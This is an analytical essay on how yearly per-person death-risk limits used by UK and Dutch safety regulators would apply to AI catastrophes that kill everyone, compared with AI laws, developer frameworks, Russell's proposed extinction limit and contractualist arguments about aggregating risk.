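# Per-person risk limits and AI catastrophes that would kill everyone

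## How a yearly risk limit per person works, and what it permits when one event kills everyone

Many safety regulators limit the chance that any one person dies in a given year from a hazard such as a chemical plant, a nuclear power station, a railway line or a river behind a dike. An analyst estimates the yearly probability that the hazard kills a given person who lives or works near it. If the estimate is above the regulator's limit, the operator has to reduce the risk. Several countries use a limit of one in a million a year. Cornwell and Meyer (1997), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”*, compared the criteria of four governments and Venezuela's national oil company and concluded that one in a million was generally the upper limit of acceptable risk to an individual, although Hong Kong accepted ten times as much.

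Regulators wrote yearly per-person risk limits for hazards that kill only some people, but researchers also discuss AI catastrophes that would kill everyone. In such a catastrophe, each person's chance of dying equals the chance that the catastrophe happens, so a limit of one in a million per person per year permits a yearly probability of human extinction of up to one in a million. People on all sides accept this arithmetic but disagree about whether the limit is strict enough, and some doubt that a per-person limit is the right tool at all.

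### Three ways to measure a deadly hazard

*An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* summarises about 25 measures of risk to life and economic risk, each a mathematical function of an event's probability and consequences. The argument about extinction draws mainly on three measures and one kind of graph.

*Individual risk* is the yearly probability that one given person dies from a hazard. It depends on which person the analyst chooses. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain's nuclear regulator, normally considers a hypothetical person. The example in ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) is a member of the public who lives on the boundary of a nuclear site and whose way of life brings the highest exposure to radiation. According to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, an article on flood safety in the Netherlands, Dutch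 policy on industrial hazards uses an average, unprotected person who never leaves a given spot. This makes individual risk a property of a place, so analysts can draw it on a map as contour lines around a plant. Cornwell and Meyer point out that 2, 20 or 200 people at the same location all run the same individual risk.

*Expected deaths* are calculated by multiplying the number of deaths in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. For example, an invented factory can have three kinds of accident. A small fire has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year and kills 2 people. An explosion has a 1 in 100 chance and kills 50. A toxic release has a 1 in 1,000 chance and kills 400. The expected deaths are 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4, or 1.1 a year. This is the average over a very long run of years in which the factory stays as it is.

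The expected deaths in a population are the sum of every person's individual risk, whether those people die one at a time or all together. The same individual risk can therefore produce very different totals, depending on how many people are exposed to it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter on how engineers set limits on risks to life, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a death through a technical fault. The expected deaths are 0.01 a year if the maker sells 1,000 of them and 100 a year if it sells 10 million. The public may well be indignant at the higher total, even though nobody's individual risk has changed.

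*Societal risk* is how likely a hazard is to kill various numbers of people in a single event. Describing it takes more than one number, so analysts usually draw it as an *F-N curve*, a graph of the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. For the factory, F at each N is the sum of the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least N people. All three kinds of accident kill at least 2 people, so F at N = 2 is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.111 a year. Only the explosion and the toxic release kill 3 or more, so F is 0.011 from N = 3 to N = 50. Only the release kills more than 50, so F is 0.001 from N = 51 to N = 400, and zero above that. An F-N curve never rises as N grows, and analysts usually plot both axes on logarithmic scales because frequencies and death tolls each range over many powers of ten. Unlike individual risk, the curve changes when more people move in next to the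 factory. Some regulators also draw a limit on the same graph, an F-N line, to restrict large accidents separately.

### The UK bands for members of the public

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator of workplace safety in Great Britain, sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The highest risks are unacceptable, and HSE would rule out an activity that carries them whatever its benefits, except for exceptional reasons. For a member of the public on whom others impose a risk in the wider interest of society, this region begins at an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Risks below 1 in a million a year are broadly acceptable. Risks between these two limits are tolerable, meaning that people put up with them to secure a benefit, provided the operator has made them as low as is reasonably practicable.

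ONR uses the same two numbers in its targets for the risk that accidents at a nuclear site pose to people off the site. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites them as one example of how other industries decide what risk to accept. HSE says on its website that the framework and its principles have not changed and that it still relies on them.

HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) compares a one-in-a-million chance to picking out one particular grain from a pound of sugar, which holds about a million grains. On TU Delft's figures, constant exposure to a yearly risk of this size shortens an average life by about one day. The risk from gas in the home is similar. HSE calculated that in the late 1990s, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year.

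The broadly acceptable level is the risk below which HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. HSE calls its numbers guidelines, which inspectors should read with common sense and may need to adapt to society's concerns. The legal duty to reduce risk wherever reasonably practicable still applies at every level, and ONR warns operators that meeting the lower target does not free them from it. A cap of one in a million therefore "permits" an event only in the sense that the regulator, judging by individual risk alone, would not normally ask for the risk to be reduced further.

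### From a person's risk to the probability of the event

Two things have to happen for a hazard to kill a given person in a given year. The accident has to occur, and it has to kill that person. The probability of both is the probability of the accident multiplied by the probability that the person dies if it occurs, and this product is TU Delft's formula for individual risk. For a person picked at random from the whole population, the chance of dying if the event occurs is simply the share of the population that the event kills, its *death fraction*. Hence:

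individual risk = event probability × death fraction

Suppose a regulator caps individual risk at some level L. Dividing both sides by the death fraction shows what the cap permits:

permitted event probability = L ÷ death fraction

TU Delft works through this step for Dutch floods. If the limit on individual risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and a flood kills one in ten of the people in its path, the permitted probability of a flood is 0.00001 ÷ 0.1, or 1 in 10,000 a year. The dikes can be allowed to fail more often than the limit per person because most people survive most floods.

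As the death fraction rises, that leeway shrinks, and at a death fraction of 1 it is gone. With a world population of 8 billion, the two UK figures give these results:

| Share of humanity that the event kills | Deaths | Yearly event probability at an individual risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Yearly event probability at an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
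| 1% | 80 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 800 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 8 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In each column, an event that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, so expected deaths stay fixed at 8,000 a year for the one-in-a-million cap and 800,000 a year for the upper limit. The bottom row covers extinction. Under a literal reading of the UK bands, an extinction event would be broadly acceptable if its yearly probability were below one in a million, and intolerable only above 1 in 10,000. HSE has never proposed applying the bands to such an event. It developed the approach for nuclear power stations and extended it to other risks from work.

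An AI catastrophe might kill 1% of humanity in most of the ways it could unfold and everyone in a few of them. The formula still works if the death fraction is an average over those possibilities. *Expected deaths* also depend on this average. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI might cause a civilisational disaster, writes the expected loss from an event as its probability times the average loss if it occurs. If a catastrophe has a 99% chance of killing 1% of humanity and a 1% chance of killing everyone, the average death fraction is 0.0199, and a cap of one in a million permits a catastrophe about once in 20,000 years. One in a hundred of those catastrophes would cause extinction, so the permitted yearly probability of extinction is about 1 in 2 million.

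Extinction kills everyone, so the probability that a hazard causes extinction can't exceed any person's individual risk of dying from it. Enforcing a cap of one in a million on individual risk therefore also limits the probability of extinction from that hazard to one in a million or less. The dispute is only about whether that limit is low enough for extinction. Individual risk in this sense counts only deaths, so it excludes a catastrophe that left everyone alive but took away humanity's control over its future.

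### Three hazards that look the same to each person

We can compare three hazards that threaten the whole world. Scattered accidents kill people one at a time and independently. A 1% event kills 80 million people, chosen at random, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. An extinction event kills everyone and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year.

| Hazard | Each person's yearly risk | Expected deaths a year | Standard deviation of yearly deaths | Chance of a year without deaths |
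|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered accidents | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | about 89 | practically zero |
| 1% event | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | about 800,000 | 99.99% |
| Extinction event | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | about 8 million | 99.9999% |

These hazards differ in the last two columns. A regulator who looks only at individual risk cannot tell them apart, and neither can one who looks at expected deaths, because any hazard that gives each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-million risk of death causes 8,000 expected deaths.

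The standard deviation measures how far the yearly death toll typically differs from its average. For scattered accidents it is the square root of n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of people and p is the individual risk. With 8 billion people and a risk of one in a million, this comes to 89. The toll would lie between roughly 7,800 and 8,200 in about 95 years out of 100, so a statistician could estimate the risk closely from a single year's deaths. When everyone dies together, the standard deviation is instead n times the square root of p × (1 − p), which is 8 million. In almost all years the toll would be zero, and the standard deviation is this large only because of the one-in-a-million chance that all 8 billion people die.

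One formula covers all three rows. If r is the correlation between the deaths of any two people, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

For scattered accidents r is 0, because the deaths are independent of one another. For the 1% event r is about 0.01. For the extinction event r is exactly 1, because extinction is a *perfectly correlated hazard*, one that kills everyone exposed to it or no one. The number of people and the individual risk are the same in all three rows, so the difference between 89 and 8 million comes entirely from r, which a limit on individual risk does not restrict because it applies only to p.

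Even people who work with these measures can overlook r. A TU Delft chapter compares a system that fails once in 100 years and kills one person with a system that fails once in 10,000 years and kills 100. Both have expected deaths of 0.01 a year. The chapter reports standard deviations of 0.0995 and 0.1000 because it uses the formula for independent deaths in both cases, even though the 100 people die in the same failure. The correct standard deviation for the second system is about 1, ten times that of the first.

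The three hazards have very different curves on an F-N graph. The curve for scattered accidents starts at 8,000 events a year for N = 1 and falls to zero at N = 2, since no accident kills two people. The curve for the 1% event stays at 1 in 10,000 a year up to 80 million deaths. The curve for the extinction event is a hundred times lower and extends to 8 billion deaths. Adding up F over every value of N gives the expected deaths per year, which is 8,000 for all three hazards, though this is hard to see on a logarithmic plot.

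Regulators have long known that individual risk is an incomplete measure. HSE wrote of nuclear power that the risk to an individual is "not an adequate measure of the total risks", because the number of people at risk matters too. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* argues that a limit on individual risk cannot, on its own, stop accidents with many deaths from happening too often. Its reason is that a toxic cloud may drift far beyond the zone where the average yearly risk is high, so a district where every resident's individual risk is low can still lose hundreds of people in one accident. ONR observes that a rare, severe hazard and a frequent, minor one can have similar numerical risk but very different characters, and that the estimate for the rare hazard is usually far less certain because there is little experience to base it on.

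These papers were written with industrial accidents, floods and reactor failures in mind, with death tolls from a handful to several thousand. The arithmetic holds at any scale, but it does not show whether the extinction event is worse than 8,000 scattered deaths a year. Someone who thinks only expected deaths matter will find nothing in the table to worry about.

### The most exposed person and the average person

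With an ordinary hazard, a limit on individual risk is stricter than it looks, because regulators apply it to the person at greatest risk and most people face much less. HSE estimated that most people who live near a nuclear station face a risk from it of about one in a million a year. Some face up to ten times that risk, and a handful slightly more, while the average person elsewhere in the country faces a far lower risk than any of them.

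A per-person limit also keeps total expected deaths low when most people face much less risk than the most exposed person. Suppose a plant exposes 10,000 neighbours to the limit of one in a million a year each, and threatens nobody else. The expected deaths are 0.01 a year, or one in a century. If an extinction event just meets the same limit, all 8 billion people face that risk, and the expected deaths are 8,000 a year, or 800,000 times as many.

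For a hazard that kills everyone, the most exposed person faces the same risk as the average person. The death fraction is the average, over the whole population, of each person's chance of dying if the event occurs. If everyone dies, that average is 1, and since no one's chance can exceed 1, each person's chance must be 1. A Dutch planner can refuse a permit for houses inside the one-in-a-million contour around a chemical plant, and a family can move out of it. A map of extinction risk would have no contours, because the risk would be the same everywhere on Earth.

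For catastrophes that fall short of extinction, the permitted frequency can depend on whether the limit applies to the average person or the most exposed person. If an event would kill everyone in one half of the world and no one in the other half, its death fraction is 0.5, so a yearly limit of one in a million on the *average* person's risk permits it once in 500,000 years. The same limit on the *most exposed* person's risk permits it only once in a million years, because everyone in the affected half is certain to die if it happens. Dividing the limit by the death fraction gives the right answer for the most exposed person only when an event threatens everyone equally, as extinction does.

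Distance also keeps the risks from ordinary hazards from adding up. Someone who lives beside one chemical works usually does not live beside twenty, so limiting the risk from each plant mostly limits each person's total risk. HSE noticed that this does not hold for large nuclear accidents, because their effects spread widely and any reactor in a national programme could cause one. The risk that matters is then the total from all the reactors, not the risk from a single plant. Every source of extinction risk threatens every person. If twenty AI systems each had an independent one-in-a-million chance a year of causing extinction, each system would meet the cap, but each person would run a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year. A one-in-a-million limit on the total would have to allow each source only a share of that risk.

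### From one year to a century

The limits are yearly, and a hazard that stays in place has a new chance to strike each year. Let the yearly probability of extinction be one in a million and let it stay constant. The chance of getting through one year is 0.999999, and the chance of getting through a hundred years is that number multiplied by itself a hundred times. The probability of extinction within the century is

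1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100 = 0.000099995

or very nearly 1 in 10,000. For probabilities this small, multiplying the yearly figure by the number of years gives almost the same answer, with a slight excess because extinction can happen only once. Over a thousand years the probability is about 1 in 1,000. At HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, it would be almost exactly 1% over a century.

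The three hazards look more different over a hundred years than over one. If the population stays at 8 billion, scattered accidents will kill about 800,000 people, and the total will almost certainly be within 2,000 of that. The event that kills 1% of people has about a 1% chance of happening at least once, with 80 million deaths each time. The extinction event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and otherwise kills nobody. Expected deaths over the century are still about 800,000 in each case.

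The calculation assumes a constant yearly probability, which may not hold for a new technology. If the chance of extinction were one in a million in each of 99 years of the century and 1 in 1,000 in the remaining year, the total for the century would be about 1 in 900, nearly all of it from that one year. The risk in that year would be a thousand times the cap. Averaging over the century would hide this, because the average is about 11 in a million a year, which is within HSE's tolerable region.

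## The limits that AI laws, developers and researchers use now

The AI laws of California and New York and the safety policies of the largest AI companies do not cap anyone's yearly risk of death. Most of them specify either a size of disaster that companies should prevent or a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, without attaching a probability. Some researchers have proposed limits on *expected harm*, which analysts calculate the same way as expected deaths but can also express in money or injuries. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a numerical limit on the probability of extinction.

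### Laws that name a size of event

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both laws require these developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the harm has to come from a single incident.

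This definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no probability, so a company cannot use it to work out whether a yearly chance of 1 in 100 is low enough, or only 1 in 100 million. It also puts very different events in one category. An incident with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 51 people causes about 0.05 expected deaths a year, while an extinction event with the same probability causes 8 million.

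SB 53 leaves the details to large developers, who have to publish a framework, a policy document that describes how they manage such risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, a developer whose general-purpose model poses systemic risks can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories have to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for risk management. In both places, the limit that applies in practice is in a document that the developer writes.

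### What the developers' frameworks limit

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company mitigated them. Most have done so with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. METR, which evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published policies.

Anterola and colleagues compared the wording that the three main developers were using by July 2026. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 has a similar threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, and a higher one for weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 comes closest to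 the language of risk, since its threshold depends on whether a model's help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no figure for that harm.

Capability is only a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises capability thresholds for neglecting outside factors such as the threat landscape, which can change the risk even when the model stays the same. A developer's response to a model also depends on which thresholds the developer has set, as two releases in April 2026 showed. In tests on a simulated corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber risk and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview, though stronger in these tests, triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks.

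In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. Every company scored below 25% on stating a *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot see that level or notice when it rises. Several companies also measured their risk against that of competitors, so the whole industry could become more dangerous while each company still met its own standard.

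SaferAI took its criteria from an earlier proposal led by one of the same researchers, and its scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the scoring. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) also describes capability thresholds as the usual practice, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) finds little discussion in AI governance of a risk tolerance accepted by society.

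### Expected harm for misuse, speed for automated research

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common minimum threshold that outsiders could check at every company. For misuse, where a person does harm with the help of AI, they start from expected harm. They calculate it separately for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They measure the risk from AI as the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. For ransomware against large firms, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and suppose that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 5,000. If 60% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the model adds $12 billion of harm a year. Across ten types of attack, they estimate that the model would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if the public could use it freely.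 To bring this below $1 billion, the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

The researchers acknowledge that most of these inputs are their own assumptions. They compared the $1 billion figure from SB 53, which counts damage from one incident, with a yearly total. About $50 billion of that total comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and simple malware, so a model could exceed $1 billion many times over without making any single catastrophe more likely.

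The researchers do not apply their formula to extinction. If a regulator treated the law's 50 deaths like its $1 billion, as a cap on yearly expected harm, the yearly probability of an event that would kill all 8 billion people could be at most 50 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 160 million. That is 160 times stricter than a cap of one in a million on individual risk.

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger cyber safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated network attack at a fixed computing budget. They would keep this rule even if their dollar estimates of expected harm changed. They give no number for biological weapons. Successful sophisticated attacks with these weapons are practically unknown in the modern era, so nobody can check estimates of the number of attempts, their chance of success or the death toll against experience.

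The researchers treat automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, differently because it has no precedent and no single route to harm that they could model. It could make every kind of misuse worse by speeding up progress, and it could make people more likely to lose control of AI systems. The researchers looked for the least demanding threshold that the companies' own policies already imply, rather than estimating the harm. Anthropic's threshold is two years' worth of progress in one year. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI's threshold is fifteen months of progress in three months, and both thresholds put AI twelve months ahead of trend. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is compatible with either.

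The proposed limit is therefore progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. Progress up to Mythos Preview did not reach it. Anthropic's index of model capabilities rose 16 points in the 134 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast.

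Of the paper's three kinds of risk, the researchers link automated research most closely to loss of control, which they say could become catastrophic in the extreme. But the limit on automated research, five times the trend in AI progress, isn't defined in terms of deaths or probability. Progress could stay below that limit whether the yearly chance of extinction was one in a billion or one in ten.

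### The UK nuclear figures and their units

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts AI with industries that use probabilities. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The paper gives the two UK nuclear limits, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, as risks of death "per plant-year".

The limits cover different periods of time, so they have to be converted before they can be compared. One in a billion is an hourly limit, and an AI system that ran all year with that hourly chance of causing extinction would have a yearly chance of about 1 in 114,000. That is nearly nine times the broadly acceptable level of one in a million per year.

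In the 2020 revision of its safety assessment principles, ONR gives both UK figures as yearly risks of death to one person, not as risks per plant. For someone outside the site, the risk has to include all potential accidents at all the facilities on the site. ONR has separate targets for a single facility. A facility that just met them would give the person at greatest risk outside the site a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 at the upper level and about 1 in 10 million at the lower. If "plant" in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* means one facility, the paper's figures are ten times too lenient. If it means a whole site, the figures are right, but a reader could still mistake them for the probability of an accident.

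For a reactor, that mistake would change the answer, because a radiation release would not always kill the most exposed neighbour. For extinction, the two probabilities are equal, so the mistake makes no difference.

A regulator who treated each AI model as a separate plant would give every model its own risk allowance of one in a million, and the total risk would grow with the number of models. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) adds up the risks that a site's facilities pose to each person. By that reasoning, all the models would have to share a single allowance.

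ONR also has a target for societal risk, which does concern the accident itself. It derives from HSE's suggestion that an accident causing one hundred to several hundred deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. Applying this frequency unchanged to extinction would permit ten times as much risk as the per-person level does, because HSE suggested it for accidents that kill hundreds of people, not billions.

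### Russell's limit on extinction

Stuart Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, told NDTV that he wants governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence (*Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*). In late 2025 he suggested a level for extinction in an interview with Damian Whitworth (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). He reasoned that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, presumably also per year.

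With 8 billion people, that range means 80 to 8 expected deaths a year. Each person's risk would be 100 to 1,000 times lower than the broadly acceptable level. The table shows the result of applying each kind of limit to extinction.

| Limit | What it restricts | Yearly probability of extinction it would permit | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act definition | Size of an event | No figure | No figure |
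| Developers' capability thresholds | Abilities of a model | No figure | No figure |
| Five times trend for three months, from Anterola and colleagues | Speed of AI progress | No figure | No figure |
| ONR, upper level for the public | One person's risk | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| ONR, lower level for the public | One person's risk | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 50 deaths a year, adapted from SB 53 | Expected deaths | 1 in 160 million | 50 |
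| Russell, less strict end | Probability of extinction | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Russell, stricter end | Probability of extinction | 1 in a billion | 8 |

Russell's principle is that a worse event should be rarer, but it does not determine how much rarer. In the interview, he says extinction has to be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports a version of his argument that starts from a meltdown risk of one in a million a year, ten times higher than in the interview. This version compares an acceptable extinction risk of 1 in 100 million with the risk from an asteroid. Russell also gives that extinction figure in the interview, despite the different starting point, so it looks more like a judgement about extinction than a result calculated from reactor safety.

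Russell's extinction figure also doesn't follow from giving both events the same expected deaths. If a meltdown would kill 1,000 people, a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million means 0.0001 expected deaths a year. Extinction would need a yearly chance of 1 in 80 trillion to match that. Russell also doesn't say whether his meltdown figure is for one reactor or for all of them. If it is for one, the limit would allow a 1 in 25,000 yearly chance of a meltdown somewhere in a world with 400 reactors, while his extinction figure appears to cover AI as a whole.

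Russell concluded that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Multiplying an annual limit of 1 in 100 million by 100,000, or one of 1 in a billion by a million, gives a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. He may have been thinking of company leaders' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Whitworth lists several between 10% and 25%, without a time frame. Spread evenly over a century, 10% comes to about 1 in 950 a year.

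A shorter period makes the gap larger. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 95 a year, roughly one million to ten million times Russell's limits. These estimates are personal judgements, so they cannot show how far AI is from meeting such a limit. Koch reports that Russell would require developers to show before deploying a product that the risk of losing control is below a set threshold. It is uncertain whether anyone could demonstrate a probability that small.

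## The view that a limit on each person's risk is enough

Russell's limits on extinction are far stricter than a yearly risk of one in a million per person. Someone who accepts the arithmetic can still think the per-person limit is strict enough, because they think regulators should care how likely each person is to die, not how many would die together. Regulators have not made this argument about extinction. Its best defence combines risk analysts' arguments about very small probabilities with moral philosophers' arguments about justifying risks to each person.

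### The case for looking at one person at a time

For a woman who can expect to live another 40 years, a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year reduces her expected life by about 21 minutes. The loss is the same whether the danger is a faulty boiler that would kill only her or an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone. If she can reasonably ignore the boiler, her interest in her own survival gives her no reason to worry more about the catastrophe.

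A cap also protects people whom a limit on total deaths could leave in danger. Suppose a plant gives each of ten neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year and threatens nobody else. The expected deaths are 0.01 a year, so a regulator who looked at totals might approve it. HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 would rule it out, because the limit applies to each neighbour separately.

A single limit on each person's risk makes it easier to treat hazards consistently. Someone could reasonably ask why a chemical plant may expose them to a one-in-a-million risk of death when an AI company may impose only one in a billion, since the harm to them would be the same. Regulators could also enforce the limit without first agreeing on what humanity's future is worth.

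The most disputed part of the defence concerns adding up risks across people. Defenders argue that if each of 8 billion people has only a trivial reason to object, then nobody has a serious one, and no one person suffers the total loss of 8,000 expected deaths.

### Treating one in a million as negligible

In *Risk Evaluation and the Probability-Threshold Position*, Shrader-Frechette (1985) examines the claim that society may ignore risks below a certain probability, usually a yearly chance of death of one in a million. Its supporters thought that hazards had never been so low and that governments were spending too much on removing the last traces of risk. Everyday behaviour gives them some support. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) cites a figure of roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. Ten trips therefore carry a risk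 of about one in a million, and few people hesitate to take them.

Shrader-Frechette argues that a risk is not negligible just because its probability is low. One reason is that the probability depends on how an analyst describes the hazard. The US nuclear industry generally accepted a core-melt probability of 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. She points out that at this rate, 150 reactors running for 30 years would have about a 1 in 4 chance of at least one melt. A defender of the limit can answer this objection by applying the limit to the total risk from all sources in a fixed period.

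Her complaint that the threshold neglects consequences is harder to answer for extinction. For an ordinary hazard, the threshold concerns one person's death, so the consequence is already fixed. A regulator can also ignore a one-in-a-million individual risk from a chemical plant without ignoring every plant accident that has that probability. But extinction kills everyone, so ignoring the individual risk means ignoring the event as well.

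Shrader-Frechette preferred an earlier proposal by Okrent and Whipple, which set a yearly limit on individual risk of 1 in 10,000 for technologies essential to society, 1 in 100,000 for beneficial ones and 1 in a million for peripheral ones. The proposal takes some account of why people might accept a risk, but it abandons a single standard for every hazard.

### Justifying a risk to each person

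Contractualists offer a deeper reason not to add risks up. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right only if one could justify it to every person it affects. The more a person stands to lose from an option, the stronger their complaint against it, and we should choose the option whose strongest single complaint is weakest. In one of Scanlon's examples, Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. We should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose nearly as much as Jones.

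Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) extends this theory to risk. His *ex ante* contractualism judges complaints by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of death grounds a complaint one-thousandth as strong as certain death does. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others. If full health is worth 10 to each child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safe one 8. The risky vaccine will kill about 1,000 of them, but we could tell each child that we did what was best for them when we had to choose.

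The children's risks in this example are independent, but the argument does not depend on this. Suppose the risky vaccine instead had a 0.1% chance of failing in all million children at once. Each child's prospects, including Ann's, would still be worth 9.99. Anyone who approves of the independent risk on these grounds therefore has to approve of the shared one too.

A standard objection to ex ante contractualism, about victims we cannot identify, also does not apply to extinction. Rüger imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose heavy glass will save the occupants but leave their well-being at 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, killing the person in the ordinary box gives each hostage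 an expected well-being of about 9.62, and sparing that person gives about 9.52. Ex ante contractualists then have to let the villain kill that person, even though the death is as certain as Zeta's would have been. Extinction does not raise this problem because everyone would share the same fate.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, applies contractualism to AI. In her example, a philanthropist can either save ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and the research would halve that chance. In expectation the research saves 50 lives, but it improves each citizen's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million. Curran concludes that contractualists must save the patients. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* raises the similar question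 of what a real donor could say to a poor parent whose child may die because money was moved from malaria prevention to reducing risks such as extinction.

These arguments do not set a fixed limit on each person's risk. The patients' complaints override the citizens' because they are much stronger. If halving the risk imposed no serious burden on anyone, contractualists would have to halve it, whether it started at one in a million or one in a billion.

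Never adding complaints together can also leave a large population with very little protection. On Ann's scale, a paralysed leg is a loss of 2 points. If sparing one man that injury gave everyone else a 10% chance of dying together, each of them would lose 1 point in expectation, so the man's complaint would be the strongest. Many philosophers therefore accept *limited aggregation*, which lets many smaller losses outweigh a larger one if each is serious enough in comparison. For example, enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but headaches are too minor to do so in any number.

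A defender of the cap must then decide whether a tiny risk of death is more like losing a limb or having a headache. Curran would count a smaller loss only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear it to spare someone else the larger one. In one example, Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a very small risk of being killed by a car, and most people would think it wrong of him to stay where he is. On this test, tiny risks of death therefore do not count against near-certain death. The test sets no numerical threshold below which risks stop counting, though, and Harry would not have to run the same risk to spare a stranger a few minutes' delay.

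Frick, the leading defender of the ex ante view, does not think that individual prospects decide everything, so he gives no support to the claim that a limit on each person's risk is enough. Francis imagines a choice between saving one man, Ted, from certain death and saving 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Before the draw, each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so the ex ante view favours saving Ted. According to Francis, Frick takes such cases to show that complaints are one part of morality, and that an act's effects on people's wellbeing can outweigh them.

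### Fairness when everyone bears the same risk

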